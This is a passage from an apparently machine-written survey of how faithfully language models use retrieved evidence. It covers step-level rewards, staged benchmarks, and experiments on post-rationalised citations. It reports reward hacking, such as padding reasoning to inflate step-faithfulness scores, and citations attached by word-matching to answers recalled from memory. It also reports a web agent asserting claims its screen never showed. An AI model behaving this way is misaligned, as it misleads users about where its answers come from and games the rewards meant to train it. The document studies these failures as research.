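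Naming the type of error was harder. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell to 72.1 and GPT-5.4's to 58.4. A list of the eight types still helped with the simpler task of spotting unfaithful steps. Without it, Gemma's score on that task dropped from 77.5 to 68.8. Training on the labels that the judges had agreed on raised Qwen3-8B's score from 49.6 to 71.2.

The comparison between companies is not entirely fair to Qwen and Gemma. Pham and colleagues built the test set from traces on which the Qwen and Gemma judges disagreed, so at least one of those judges was wrong on every disputed step. The selection did not disadvantage Gemini and GPT in this way. It may explain part of Gemma's four-point deficit against the best model.

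### Paying models for supported steps

Pham and colleagues then used step labels as a reward in reinforcement learning. A small Qwen model trained on GRACE labelled each step of a response. The reward was the fraction of steps labelled faithful plus a score for the answer. The table compares this reward with one based on the answer alone. Answer scores are F1, and a Qwen3.5-27B judge determined the share of supported steps.

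| Model | Measure | Before training | Answer reward | Answer and step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Supported steps | 67.7 | 63.6 | 74.6 |
| | Answers, Wikipedia questions | 17.7 | 39.1 | 40.1 |
| | Answers, exam questions | 50.7 | 53.5 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Supported steps | 77.3 | 77.7 | 78.7 |
| | Answers, Wikipedia questions | 49.1 | 53.8 | 55.2 |
| | Answers, exam questions | 69.5 | 70.2 | 72.3 |
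| Qwen3-8B | Supported steps | 78.3 | 76.1 | 79.1 |
| | Answers, Wikipedia questions | 53.2 | 60.2 | 63.5 |
| | Answers, exam questions | 69.7 | 73.5 | 73.9 |

Rewarding only answers made the smallest and largest models answer better but support their steps less well. With the step reward, both measures improved at every size. Compared with the answer-only version, the gain in supported steps was 11 points for the smallest model and one point for the 4B model. Pham and colleagues give no margins of error.

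Grading with a second judge, from the Gemma family, showed the same pattern. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the reward model learned from labels that Qwen and Gemma judges had agreed on, and judges from the same two families then graded the result. The trained models learned to write steps that such judges accept, but people didn't check whether the steps were better.

A model can also raise a reward based on the fraction of faithful steps by padding its reasoning. A trace with one bad step out of four scores 0.75. If the model adds four sentences copied from the passage, the score rises to 0.875, even though the bad step is still there. Nie and colleagues rewarded individual steps in a similar way and added a penalty based on how much information a step contributes, to prevent this kind of reward hacking (raising the score without doing what the score is meant to measure).

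### Scoring the links in a search

GRACE starts with all the passages in front of the model. Many systems instead let the model search, read the results, think, and search again. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, scored three links in that process as part of a method they call VERITAS:

- *think–search*: whether a query follows from the reasoning just before it;
- *information–think*: whether the reasoning after a search uses what the search returned;
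- *think–answer*: whether the last piece of reasoning supports the final answer.

On HotpotQA, Search-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on whether its answers were right, scored 0.82 on the first link, 0.56 on the second and 0.77 on the third. The second link, between evidence and reasoning, was the weakest. The third score comes from a lenient test, which only requires the words of the answer to appear in the preceding reasoning. A model can write an answer there from memory as easily as one it read in the evidence.

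These scores may have little to do with accuracy. A second version of Search-R1, with an extra reward for correct formatting, got 43.6% of answers exactly right across seven benchmarks, against 43.1% for the first version, but its information–think score was 0.36 instead of 0.61 and its think–answer score was 0.15 instead of 0.81. Zhou and colleagues found in the traces that the model often went straight from the search results to another query, without writing anything about what it had found. A model can use a document without commenting on it, and the similar accuracy suggests that this one did. A low information–think score may therefore mean that the model didn't write about the documents, rather than that it ignored them.

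In training, Zhou and colleagues gave a right answer a weight of 1 and the information–think link a weight of only 0.05. They added the second reward after the model had finished one pass through the training data. Average accuracy rose from 43.1% to 44.7%, and the information–think score rose from 0.61 to 0.70. When they used the second reward from the start, the information–think score reached 0.77 but accuracy was 43.3%, which they interpret as reward hacking. The evidence for that is mixed, because both figures were higher with the early reward on two of the seven benchmarks, PopQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA.

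The gain in the information–think score also needs some discounting. Zhou and colleagues used the same 14-billion-parameter reward model to supply this score during training and to grade the trained systems. The reward model had agreed with one of the researchers on 91 of 100 examples, but those examples came from the original Search-R1. Agreement may be lower on the trained systems, because training rewards outputs that the reward model mistakenly scores highly.

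### Checking steps as they appear

A system can stop bad steps while the model is writing, instead of rewarding good ones in training. In Kwon, Yoon and Hwang's *SAFE* (2026), each step must state a single relation between two things, such as "Deptford is on the Thames". A separate verifier, a specially trained Qwen3-8B model, compares the step with the passages. If the step fails, the verifier explains the fault and suggests a correction, and the first model tries again, up to three times.

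Across five small models and three benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 76.7% without checking to 85.6% with SAFE. When the models checked their own steps, accuracy fell slightly, to 75.2%. Two stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 mini, gained about three points each, but they were tested on only 300 questions, so each gain amounts to about nine answers.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from checking. The five models scored between 67% and 81% on their own and between 84% and 86% with the verifier. The scores with the verifier are so close that it may be supplying much of the reasoning itself. Llama-3.1-8B scored 77.9% when the verifier explained the fault without suggesting a correction, and 85.4% when it suggested a correction without explaining the fault. It would be useful to compare these results with the verifier's score when it answers the questions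 by itself.

Kwon and colleagues tried to build a chain of supported relations from the gold passages to each reference answer, and failed for 3–14% of the questions, depending on the dataset. Some of these failures probably came from mistakes in extracting the relations. In the rest, the benchmark's evidence doesn't fully support its answer, so a model has to fill the gap from memory or by guessing.

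With one gold passage removed per question, three of the models still answered 44.9% of the questions correctly. Accuracy rose to 85.8% when the verifier wrote search queries and a program fetched new passages. Many answers therefore depended on the missing evidence, but the models could answer nearly half the questions from memory, from the remaining passages or by luck.

Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues (2026), in *NSF-CoT*, bring reliance into the score itself. Their method translates the supplied facts and each reasoning step into simple logical statements. It then estimates, from counterfactual changes, which facts the model relied on when it wrote the step. A solver (a program that tests whether logical statements are consistent) and a model judge check the step, which gets three scores:

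- *groundedness*: the full context supports it;
- *validity*: the facts that the model relied on support it;
- *utility*: it helps to reach the final answer.

GRACE lacks the distinction between the first two scores. If a step gives the Golden Gate Bridge's opening year as 1937 and the passage contains that year, the step is grounded, but it should fail on validity if the model got the year from memory rather than from the passage. The utility score would also catch padding. On three question-answering datasets, Pramanik and colleagues found that their method outperformed earlier ways of checking traces, including ones that only alter the trace and see whether the answer changes. But estimates of reliance remain least dependable for facts the model has already learned, and an error in translating a sentence into logic can make a good step look bad.

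### Better reliance or better writing?

Step rewards are meant to correct a fault in answer-only training. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) describes medical search systems that learn to retrieve evidence and then ignore it in favour of a guess from memory. A step reward discourages this if the trace shows the guess, but not if the model learns to write a supported step and then give the answer it would have given anyway. The evidence reward in EAPO has the same weakness.

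The step reward may change more than the writing. A model produces its answer after its steps and can draw on them, so better steps may lead to different answers. In Pham and colleagues' results, the step reward also raised scores on the exam questions, where remembered facts about the world help little. The gains over the answer-only reward were 2.5 points for the smallest model, 2.1 for the middle one and 0.4 for the largest. These gains suggest that the models used the passage better, though differences of this size could come from chance variation between training runs.

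Rewarding dependence directly can also fail. *Why2Speak* (2026) tried this on a different task, in which a model decides when to act and when to abstain. The reward was higher when disturbing the written reasoning changed the model's behaviour. None of the measures of faithfulness improved noticeably, including the one that the reward targeted. The suggested explanation is that a model can come to depend on some reasoning being present without depending on its content. Results also varied more between repeated training runs than between types of reward, so the one-point gains above could be due to variation between runs.

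A better test would give models passages with altered facts before and after training, and count how often they give the answer they remember instead of the one in the passage, as Jin and colleagues did for their training on quotations. Pham and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy and the quality of the traces, but a model could learn to write better traces without relying any more on its evidence.

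## LitTraceQA and other benchmarks that score evidence and answer in stages

A system that answers questions from the research literature may choose the wrong paper, point to the wrong table in the right paper, or misread the right table. A score for the final answer doesn't show which of these errors occurred, so some benchmarks use staged evaluation, which scores the evidence and the answer separately.

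Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LitTraceQA*, built such a benchmark from recent papers on machine learning, computer vision and language processing. The system receives a question and a list of 27,487 papers, with titles and abstracts but no full text. It must return:

- the papers that contain the answer;
- the location of the evidence, meaning its type (such as text, table or figure), its page and, for a table or figure, its number;
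- the answer, usually as a choice among options or a filled-in table.

One question asks how much two robot-training methods improved success rates in real-world tests, and across how many tasks. The answer is 28% across twelve tasks for one method and 42.5% across four tasks for the other, with each half coming from a different paper.

To make memory less useful, Liu and colleagues also put each question to three models without any papers, and dropped questions the models could answer reliably. On the robot question, all three gave plausible wrong numbers, such as 25% over four tasks. In the full collection of 4,978 questions, all three models failed on 61.9% and exactly one succeeded on the other 38.1%. Some of those successes were probably luck, since three models guessing among four options would get exactly one right answer 42% of the time. The filter only tests what those three models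 remembered, and a newer model may have trained on the papers.

### Supplying the right paper or the right evidence

A question counts as a *joint success* only if the papers, the evidence and the answer are all correct. To find out where a system fails, Liu and colleagues propose running it in three settings. In the first, it finds the papers and the evidence and answers the question. In the second, it receives the gold papers, then finds the evidence and answers the question. In the third, it receives the gold evidence and only answers the question.

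Suppose a system answers 40% of the questions correctly by itself, 55% when given the gold papers and 85% when given the gold evidence. Errors in choosing papers then lower its accuracy by about 15 points, and errors in locating evidence within those papers lower it by about 30. It answers the remaining 15% of questions incorrectly even with the gold evidence.

Liu and colleagues define these settings but report no model results for them. Results for the full task come from two systems entered in a 2026 competition, described in *PageRecall* (Chauhan, 2026) and *TRACE* (Gupta and Godara, 2026). Both were tested on the same 71 questions, 50 multiple-choice and 21 requiring a table. Scores are out of 100.

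| What the score covers | Chauhan | Gupta and Godara |
|---|---|---|
| Papers (F1) | 76.2 | 97.3 |
| Evidence locations (F1) | 44.1 | 68.5 |
| Multiple-choice answers (accuracy) | 92.0 | 98.0 |
| Table answers, rows (F1) | 42.1 | 54.2 |
| Table answers, cells (accuracy) | 24.2 | 35.1 |
| Overall score | 57.7 | 76.1 |

Both systems were much better at choosing the right option than at locating the evidence for it. This gap doesn't by itself show that they often answered without the evidence, because the evidence score also covers the harder table questions and requires an exact match. Part of Chauhan's multiple-choice score is also unrelated to evidence. His system had picked the last option 22 times out of 50, and asking each question with the options in three different orders and taking a majority vote raised accuracy from 84% to 92%.

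The overall score is the average of the paper score, the evidence score and the mean of the answer scores. A system can therefore earn credit for the right evidence on one question and the right answer on another. Neither paper reports how often a system got everything right on the same question.

### Why averages can't give the joint score

Suppose 80% of questions pass the paper stage, 60% pass the evidence stage and 70% pass the answer stage. The share that passes all three can't exceed the smallest of these shares, so it is at most 60%.

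For the lower bound, count failures. They affect 20%, 40% and 30% of the questions, which adds up to 90%. If no question fails at more than one stage, 90% of the questions fail somewhere and only 10% pass everything. If some questions fail at several stages, fewer questions fail overall and the joint score is higher. With pass rates p₁, p₂ and p₃ written as fractions, the joint success rate J must satisfy

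max(0, p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2) ≤ J ≤ min(p₁, p₂, p₃)

Ten questions are enough to reach both extremes:

| | Wrong papers | Wrong evidence | Wrong answer | Everything right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures on different questions | 1–2 | 3–6 | 7–9 | 10 |
| Failures on the same questions | 1–2 | 1–4 | 1–3 | 5–10 |

The two rows have the same stage averages, but the second system succeeds at all three stages on six times as many questions. Multiplying the three rates gives an estimated joint success rate of 33.6%, but this assumes that the stages are independent. They probably aren't, because some questions are harder than others at every stage.

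The range can be narrower when one stage depends on another. An evidence location in LitTraceQA includes the paper it comes from. If a question cannot pass the evidence stage without the right papers, every paper failure is also an evidence failure. At most 70% of the questions then fail at least one stage, so the joint score lies between 30% and 60%, which is still too wide a range to rank most systems.

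The published scores are even less informative, because F1 gives partial credit. An average evidence score of 68.5 could mean that the evidence was perfect for about two-thirds of the questions, or that it was incomplete for all of them. If joint success requires complete evidence, the joint score consistent with these averages could be anywhere from 0% to 68% for Gupta and Godara's system, and from 0% to 44% for Chauhan's. To find the actual score, evaluators have to count joint successes question by question.

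In a companion competition, systems answer questions about driving scenes filmed by several cameras and must also identify the camera views that support each answer. *GroundSight at GroundLM 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) reports joint accuracy of 71.19% for a first attempt and 88.14% after several rounds of checking. The later rounds also used tendencies estimated from the validation questions, so some of the gain may not reflect better use of the images.

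### Tracing one system's failures

Chauhan's system originally chose four pages from each paper by matching keywords, and a language model then located the evidence in them. To find out which part was failing, he examined 97 question-paper pairs in which the system had found the right paper. The four pages included a gold page in 52 cases. The model cited a location in 48 of these, and 45 of those locations were on the right page. In the 45 cases without a gold page, the model could have cited nothing, but it cited a location 31 times and was right only 7 times.

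Chauhan concluded that choosing pages was the bottleneck and changed the system to show the model the whole paper whenever it fits. On the 55 public development questions, the evidence score rose from 38.4 to 45.6, a much smaller gain than a success rate of 45 out of 48 would suggest. The evidence score requires the right page, type and object number, and it covers papers that the system never found. Finding evidence in a whole paper, about 24 pages on average, may also be harder than finding it in four. A measurement like this can identify a weak stage without predicting how much fixing it will improve the whole system.

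All seven correct citations made without a gold page were to tables or figures. The prompt listed every caption and its page number, so the model could cite "Figure 3" correctly without having received the text of that page.

An error at one stage usually causes errors at later ones. If a system misses a paper, it can't cite the evidence inside it, so the missed paper also lowers its evidence score. Chauhan avoided this by counting only cases where the system had chosen the right paper. But a paper error can be harmless to later stages. An earlier version of his system added extra papers to bring each set up to four. Removing the extra papers raised the paper score from 51.7 to 76.2 and the overall score from 48.9 to 56.8. The paper score makes up a third of the overall score, so its rise accounts for the whole improvement, and the evidence and answers hardly changed.

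### Three other designs

*CellularS2-Bench* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses "stage" to mean a level of difficulty. Its 13,851 items test whether models understand the technical standards for mobile networks. Stage 1 has 5,500 items that a model can answer from a single clause. The 5,000 items in stage 2 require an answer and the number of the clause, table or figure that supports it. The 3,351 items in stage 3 require a model to combine clauses or to recognise security weaknesses. Domain experts wrote or checked each item, and two auditors had to approve it. Agreement between annotators was moderate to good, with a kappa of 0.64 to 0.80.

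An advantage of clause numbers is that they don't depend on page layout. But each stage has different questions, so a lower score at stage 2 than at stage 1 could come from the citation requirement or from harder questions. Asking the same questions with and without the requirement would show whether the requirement itself lowers scores.

*DRAGON* (Iyengar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a diagram, a question and the correct answer. The model must draw boxes around everything needed to verify the answer, such as a bar in a chart, its label and the axis. With one of the three prompts, the model first lists the evidence in words and then draws the boxes.

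On science diagrams, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.8% on a measure of overlap with the reference boxes. Listing the evidence before drawing the boxes had no consistent effect. It raised Kimi K2.5's overlap from 18.3% to 20.9%, left Claude's almost unchanged and lowered Gemini 3 Pro's from 18.4% to 11.0%.

Iyengar and colleagues conclude that models often answer correctly without being able to identify the regions that support the answer. Their experiment can't establish this because they gave the models the answers. Low overlap might also mean that a model recognised the right part of the diagram but couldn't express its position in coordinates. The test measures how well a model can find support for an answer it already has, which is the skill that post-rationalisation requires.

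In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) score the answer, the citations and the influence of each document separately. They tested a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 7,405 HotpotQA questions. It answered 53.5% correctly, and its citations scored 71.6 out of 100 when matched against the titles of the gold documents. A matching title doesn't show that the document supports the claim it is cited for.

The two averages imply that the model often cited the right documents and still gave a wrong answer. Even if every correct answer had perfect citations, those questions would contribute only 53.5 points to the citation score, so the other 18 must come from questions the model got wrong. Faizan and Alharthi also infer that some correct answers had poor citations, which is likely but doesn't follow from the averages.

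Their system measures influence by removing each document in turn and answering again. With ten documents, this takes eleven runs per question, so they left it out of the full test and gave one example. The question was whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model answered correctly and cited both gold documents, but the influence test labelled one of them as weak and seven uncited documents as influential.

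This example is less striking than it looks. The influence score runs from 0 to 1 and depends mostly on how much the answer's wording changes, and it averaged 0.97 here. If that average is over the ten documents, each must have scored at least about 0.65, including the supposedly weak one. Removing almost any document seems to have changed the wording a great deal, and the score can't distinguish a paraphrase from a different conclusion.

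### Answers given before the evidence appeared

In *EVIDENT*, Nam, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that operate a web browser. One agent had to report what the medical site WebMD says about burnout, but reached only a page of loosely related search results. Nothing on its screen said that WebMD recognises burnout as a real medical condition, yet the agent confidently reported that it does. The other benchmarks in this section don't separate this kind of failure from others.

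EVIDENT has 220 tasks, and a model judge checks each one against the agent's screenshots. It decides whether the agent completed the task, whether the necessary evidence appeared on screen, and whether that evidence supports the agent's main claims. Each level of success requires the previous ones, so the results are joint scores for individual tasks. The best agent, from Google's Gemini family, completed 83.2% of the tasks:

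| Outcome | Share of all tasks |
|---|---|
| The agent saw the evidence and its claims matched it | 48.6% |
| The agent saw the evidence but claimed more than it showed | 21.8% |
| The agent never saw all the necessary evidence | 12.7% |

Three people reviewed 27 of the agent's answers that the judge had placed in the last group. In 25 cases, all three agreed that necessary evidence was missing.

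*Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) uses timing in a similar way to test models that answer questions about images. In some conditions, the evidence arrives in instalments. Accuracy was 40.1%, or 28.7% if answers given before their supporting evidence arrived don't count. Those early answers can't have relied on the evidence, though some of the later ones may not have relied on it either.

### Good evidence that fails and poor evidence that passes

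The gold evidence for LitTraceQA's robot question has four items. The first gives one method's improvement and number of tasks, and the second repeats them. The third gives both numbers for the other method. The fourth is a caption that describes this other method but contains neither number. A system that cites only the first and third items has cited enough to answer the question, but only half of the gold evidence. Its evidence F1 would be 67, and it would fail the joint test if that test requires all four items.

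A system can cite the right table and still be marked wrong because its page number differs from the gold one. Chauhan found that the gold pages for tables and figures matched those in his copies 72% of the time for official editions, but only about 41% for preprints, whose pages are numbered differently. Gupta and Godara note that exact matching can penalise valid evidence on a neighbouring page. In DRAGON, annotators agreed on the complete evidence for only 73% of the circuit diagrams they compared.

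EVIDENT handles this better by specifying what an agent must find out rather than where it must look. For a question about a product protection plan, the requirements might be the plan's name, price and coverage, which the agent can get from any page that gives them. Two annotators who independently wrote such requirements agreed on 48 of 50 tasks. The drawback is that a model judge must decide whether the agent met the requirements. The judge matched human labels on 91% of a sample.

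The opposite error is to accept evidence that isn't sufficient. For *Constructing Evaluation Datasets for Procedural Reasoning*, Elshabrawy, Dass and Goel (2026) generated questions and answers from structured descriptions of course material. A program confirmed that each piece of evidence belonged to the permitted set, but they point out that this doesn't verify that the evidence is enough to support the answer. In some rejected items, for example, the answer claimed a causal link where the evidence only listed features that occur together. LitTraceQA has a similar gap for text, because it counts any sentence on the right page as the right location.

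Supplying gold evidence also changes the task by removing distractors and signaling that the answer is in the supplied text. It can leak the answer, as the extracted evidence in Guan and colleagues' test probably did. Accuracy with gold evidence is therefore an optimistic estimate of how accurate the model would be with better searching.

Requiring support can change which answers a system gives. Chauhan had a model check whether the text of the cited pages supported each answer. On the development questions, 15 of the 16 multiple-choice answers it judged unsupported were correct, as were 22 of the 25 it judged supported. Withholding the unsupported answers would have cut accuracy from 90.2% to 53.7%, because the benchmark scores a blank as a wrong answer, which gives a system no reason to withhold a guess.

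The unsupported answers didn't necessarily come from memory, because the checking model received only extracted text and would reject an answer that the system had read correctly from a figure. That explanation fits less well for one question, about an equation that was missing from the extracted text. Some versions of the system answered it correctly, and Chauhan concludes that they can't have got the answer by reading the equation.

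### What a pass at every stage leaves unproved

A joint success in LitTraceQA means that the model's answer matches the reference and that the papers and locations it cites match the gold ones. The model could still have reached the answer without relying on that evidence, or without combining the pieces of evidence.

A system could still pass by post-rationalisation, recalling the robot results and then finding and citing the pages that report them. But joint success is a stricter test than accuracy, because a system that remembers the answer but can't find its source will fail.

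A system can score better by weakening the connection between its evidence and its answer. Gupta and Godara's first system listed only the evidence it quoted while answering, and missed other valid locations. They replaced this with a component that looks for evidence independently of the one that answers. That is sensible if the goal is to find all the gold evidence, but the resulting list no longer shows what the answering component used.

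Even a model that uses the supplied text may not combine the facts in it. *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) calls this *disconnected reasoning*. In the paper's example, the question is which country became independent when the Cold War started. The supplied facts include that the Cold War started in 1947 and that India became independent in 1947. A model should use the year in one fact to find the other. But if only one fact mentions the Cold War and only one mentions a country becoming independent at a particular time, a model can pick out each without comparing the dates, and still give the right answer and cite both gold facts.

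To detect disconnected reasoning, Trivedi and colleagues divide the gold facts into two groups and run the model twice, removing a different group from the context each time. They then combine the outputs mechanically, taking the answer with the higher confidence score and merging the two lists of cited facts. If the result is correct, the model didn't need to connect the groups. Two gold facts can be divided in only one way, but four can be divided in seven, and success on any division counts as disconnected reasoning.

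XLNet, a strong model at the time, had an answer F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA. Only 17.5 of those points required combining facts, and the model could get the other 54.4 by using parts of the evidence separately. Current models are far more capable, so these figures are a poor guide to their performance, but answer F1 still gives credit for answers reached without combining facts.

Trivedi and colleagues also propose a harder test, in which the model must detect when a necessary fact is missing. Without the Cold War fact, a model that connects dates should find no link between India's independence and the question. A disconnected model would still answer "India", and might cite a different war that began in 1950.

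Both tests are harder to interpret for models that remember many facts. A current model may know that the Cold War began in 1947, supply the missing date itself and connect it correctly to India's independence. Its answer would combine memory with the supplied text, but the first test would count it as disconnected reasoning. Changing the date instead of removing it would avoid this problem. If the text said that the Cold War began in 1948 and that Burma became independent that year, a model that combined the supplied facts would answer "Burma".

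## Citations attached to fit an answer: the Command R+ experiment

A system can pass every stage of LitTraceQA by recalling an answer and then finding the pages that report it. To detect this, an evaluator has to test how the system arrived at its citations. Wallat and colleagues, who named the behaviour post-rationalisation in December 2024, tried this on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them.

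### A definition and two conditions

Let *A* be the set of documents in the model's context and *s* a statement in its answer. A citation of document *a* for *s* is *faithful* if

- *a* belongs to *A*,
- *a* supports *s*, and
- *a* had a causal effect on *s*.

The second requirement for a faithful citation is that it be correct, but a correct citation can still be unfaithful. The fuller published version, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025), also distinguishes a statement from the claim behind it. Command R+ often attaches a citation to a word or two, such as "tallest", when the claim is that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world. The cited document must support and influence that claim, not just contain the word.

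From this definition, Wallat and colleagues derive two conditions that any faithful citation must meet:

1. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model must either write a different statement or reach the same one by another route, such as another document or its memory.
2. If someone adds irrelevant documents and the answer stays the same, the citation must stay the same too.

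Outputs alone can't show that a citation fails condition 1. A model that repeats its original answer after the edit may have used the passage the first time and its memory the second, which the condition allows. Wallat and colleagues therefore left this condition for later work and tested condition 2, which needs only outputs. Both conditions are necessary, but a citation that meets them could still be unfaithful.

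### A model that picks its documents first

Command R+ seems a good candidate for faithful citation because it selects documents before it answers. Its model card, Cohere Labs' *c4ai-command-r-plus*, describes four steps, which the model writes out in order:

1. It lists the numbers of the relevant documents.
2. It lists the documents containing facts that a good answer should cite.
3. It writes the answer without citations.
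4. It writes the answer again, marking which document each fact comes from.

In Cohere's example, the user asks which penguin is the biggest in the world and supplies two documents, one on the height of emperor penguins and another on their habitat. The model lists both documents twice, writes a short answer, and then repeats the answer, citing the first document for the height and the second for the habitat.

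Command R+'s procedure resembles the evidence-first methods, but the model selects only document numbers and keeps the full text of every document in its context, so the selection doesn't restrict what it can use. The model adds citations only after it has written a complete answer.

The selection did affect which documents the model cited. Of the 1,430 answers that Wallat and colleagues tabulated, only 12 cited a document the model hadn't selected for citation. Another 820 cited everything it had selected, 522 cited only part of the selection, and 76 cited nothing. They see the gap between selection and citation as a reason to doubt the citations, but it is a weak one because a careful writer may also collect more sources than the final text needs.

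### Planting the words

The questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real user questions that Wikipedia can answer, and a search program supplied five short passages for each. One question was who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. Command R+ answered "Carl Weathers" and cited two passages. The researchers then appended the words "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, added that passage to the context and ran the model again. It gave the same answer and cited the Nixon passage along with the original two.

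They repeated this with three kinds of passage.

| Passage that received the words | Number of cases | Statement reappeared in the new answer | Model cited the planted passage for it | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, from a search for another question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% |
| Judged relevant by the model, but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% |
| Cited by the model for something else | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% |

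The rates exclude cases in which the original statement didn't reappear, because there was then no matching citation to compare.

### What the 57% measures

The abstract of the 2024 paper says that current answers often lack citation faithfulness ("up to 57% of the citations"). All 476 cases behind that figure involve a passage that the model had already marked as relevant and to which the researchers had added the model's own words. The figure therefore doesn't measure how many of the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful. The 2025 version's conclusion is more accurate, because it gives 57% as a share of insertions.

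The figure measures how readily the model cites a passage that contains the right words. The share of unfaithful citations in ordinary use could be lower or higher. It would be lower if the model took "Carl Weathers" from the two original passages and then cited every passage containing the name, because the original citations would be faithful and only the Nixon citation would not. It would be higher for a model that answered everything from memory but checked whether each passage supported the claim. That model would never cite the Nixon passage, yet none of its citations would be faithful. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) changed the facts themselves and found that 1.2–15.7% of the claims it could test came from memory, depending on the model.

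The Nixon citation is also incorrect, since a speech about the state of the nation doesn't support a claim about *Rocky*. A good support check would reject it. The experiment therefore doesn't directly show the more troubling case, where the model attaches a correct citation to an answer it already had. It does provide indirect evidence for that case, because a model that cites by matching words will sometimes match a passage that supports the claim.

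### Objections to the test

Wallat and colleagues argue that the planted passage contains the statement's words without making its claim, which would answer the objection that the passage really does contain the statement. They tested this on the 679 cases in which the model had cited a planted passage. The model produced the original statement in 115 cases (17%) when given only that passage, and in 261 (38%) when given only the passages it had originally cited. The researchers conclude that most planted passages lack the claim.

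The difference supports that conclusion, but 38% is low for passages that should contain the answer. The test evidently misses many passages that support the claim, so some of the planted passages may have supported it too. However, the model may have produced some of the 115 statements from memory, or by using the planted name as a hint.

The objection applies most strongly to the 57% figure. Adding "Carl Weathers" to the end of a speech by Nixon doesn't connect him to *Rocky*, but adding it to the end of a passage about the *Rocky* films suggests a connection. Some of these relevant passages may even have supported the claim before the researchers added anything, since we know only that the model hadn't cited them. The random passages give cleaner evidence of word matching, and the rate for those was 12%.

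A second objection is that the planted passage may have changed how the model produced its answer. Cases in which the statement disappeared were excluded, but an extra "Carl Weathers" could still make the model more confident in the name, in which case the passage did influence the answer. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the model's internal process stays the same.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested the simpler explanation that any change to the context shifts the citations. They used the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and three search agents trained from it. When they swapped in an unrelated passage without planting any words, the models cited it for the claim in 17 of 7,625 cases. In these models, at least, the planted words caused nearly all of the effect.

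Khan and Bhuyan's study also answers part of the third objection, that Wallat and colleagues tested only one model. Khan and Bhuyan allowed one citation per sentence, so a planted passage had to replace the original source to be cited. In one case, Qwen answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. They then appended "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, and the model cited that summary instead, although the article was still in its context.

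With retrieved but uncited passages, this happened for 14.0% of claims on Natural Questions, 9.1% and 14.8% on two other Wikipedia-based datasets, and 2.9% on web text. Command R+ is therefore not the only model that does this, but the frequency varies a good deal. Part of the gap between 14% and 57% probably comes from the one-citation rule. Another part arises because Khan and Bhuyan kept the cases in which the statement disappeared in their total. If Wallat and colleagues had done the same, their 57% would have been 39%. Khan and Bhuyan's summary that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful is easy to misread in the same way as the 57%.

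The three search agents had learned through rewards for correct answers, and none showed a statistically significant improvement in citation faithfulness over the original Qwen. R-Search did slightly worse on web text. These results would be expected if the reward depends only on the answer.

Khan and Bhuyan also raise a rival explanation, which neither study rules out. A model told to answer from the passages may cite a planted passage because it is following that instruction and the passage contains the words of its answer. Its citations would then mark where those words appear, whether or not it had answered from memory. That would still mislead a reader who takes a citation to show where the answer came from. Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model answering from memory should omit the citation or name its memory as the source.

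### Inside a citation decision

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the causes of a citation inside a model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used activation patching. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a set of numbers, called activations, for every token. The experimenter runs the model on two prompts that lead to different behaviour, copies some activations from one run into the other, and measures how far the behaviour changes. If it changes a lot, those activations matter for the behaviour.

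In one example, the question is "What is the capital of Uganda?" In one run the model has the document "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and in the other an unrelated sentence of the same form. The instructions are to cite the document only for information taken from it. After writing "Kampala", the model can open a citation bracket or end the sentence with a full stop. Let *D* be the model's raw score for the bracket minus its raw score for the full stop. When activations from the relevant run go into the unrelated run, the effect is

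(D after patching − D unrelated) / (D relevant − D unrelated)

An effect of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the preference for citing. If *D* is 4 with the relevant document, −2 with the unrelated one and 1 after patching, the effect is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5.

Many components together determined whether the model gave a citation. In the early layers, the model matched "Uganda" in the document with "Uganda" in the question. The question is identical in both runs, yet changing the activations at "Uganda" in the question could restore or prevent the citation. Those activations seem to encode that the name also appears in the document. Many components in the middle layers then contributed. Disrupting one of them removed more than 60% of the citation behaviour, but none could restore more than a fraction of it alone.

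If the model cited the document because its answer came from there, its internal representation of the answer should be central to the decision to cite. Van Dort and Heuss found that this representation was not among the most decisive influences. They conclude that citations rely heavily on shallow cues such as matching names, and that a citation can come from a process that runs alongside the one producing the answer.

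The evidence for name matching is good, but it doesn't show that the model ignores whether the document contains the answer. The relevant document always had both the matching name and the answer, and the unrelated one had neither, so in this test a matching name always indicated support. A document such as "Entebbe is a city in Uganda", which has the name without the answer, would separate the two cues.

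Van Dort and Heuss didn't trace how the model produced its answers, so whether citing and answering are separate processes is also unsettled. Their best evidence that they are separate comes from adjusting the components they had found. Strengthening them by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations and hardly changed how often the answers were right. Weakening a stricter selection of them removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations and slightly reduced accuracy. But on HotpotQA's multi-document questions, strengthening the components also raised the share of correct answers from 55% to 64%, so the two processes probably overlap. All of these results come from one fairly small model, and most involve a single short document.

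A model can also use its memory and the documents together. *FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) measured activity inside two Llama models as they wrote citations in long reports. The parts of the network that researchers associate with stored knowledge were more active when the cited document supported the claim than when it didn't. A correct citation therefore doesn't show that the model wrote the claim without using its memory.

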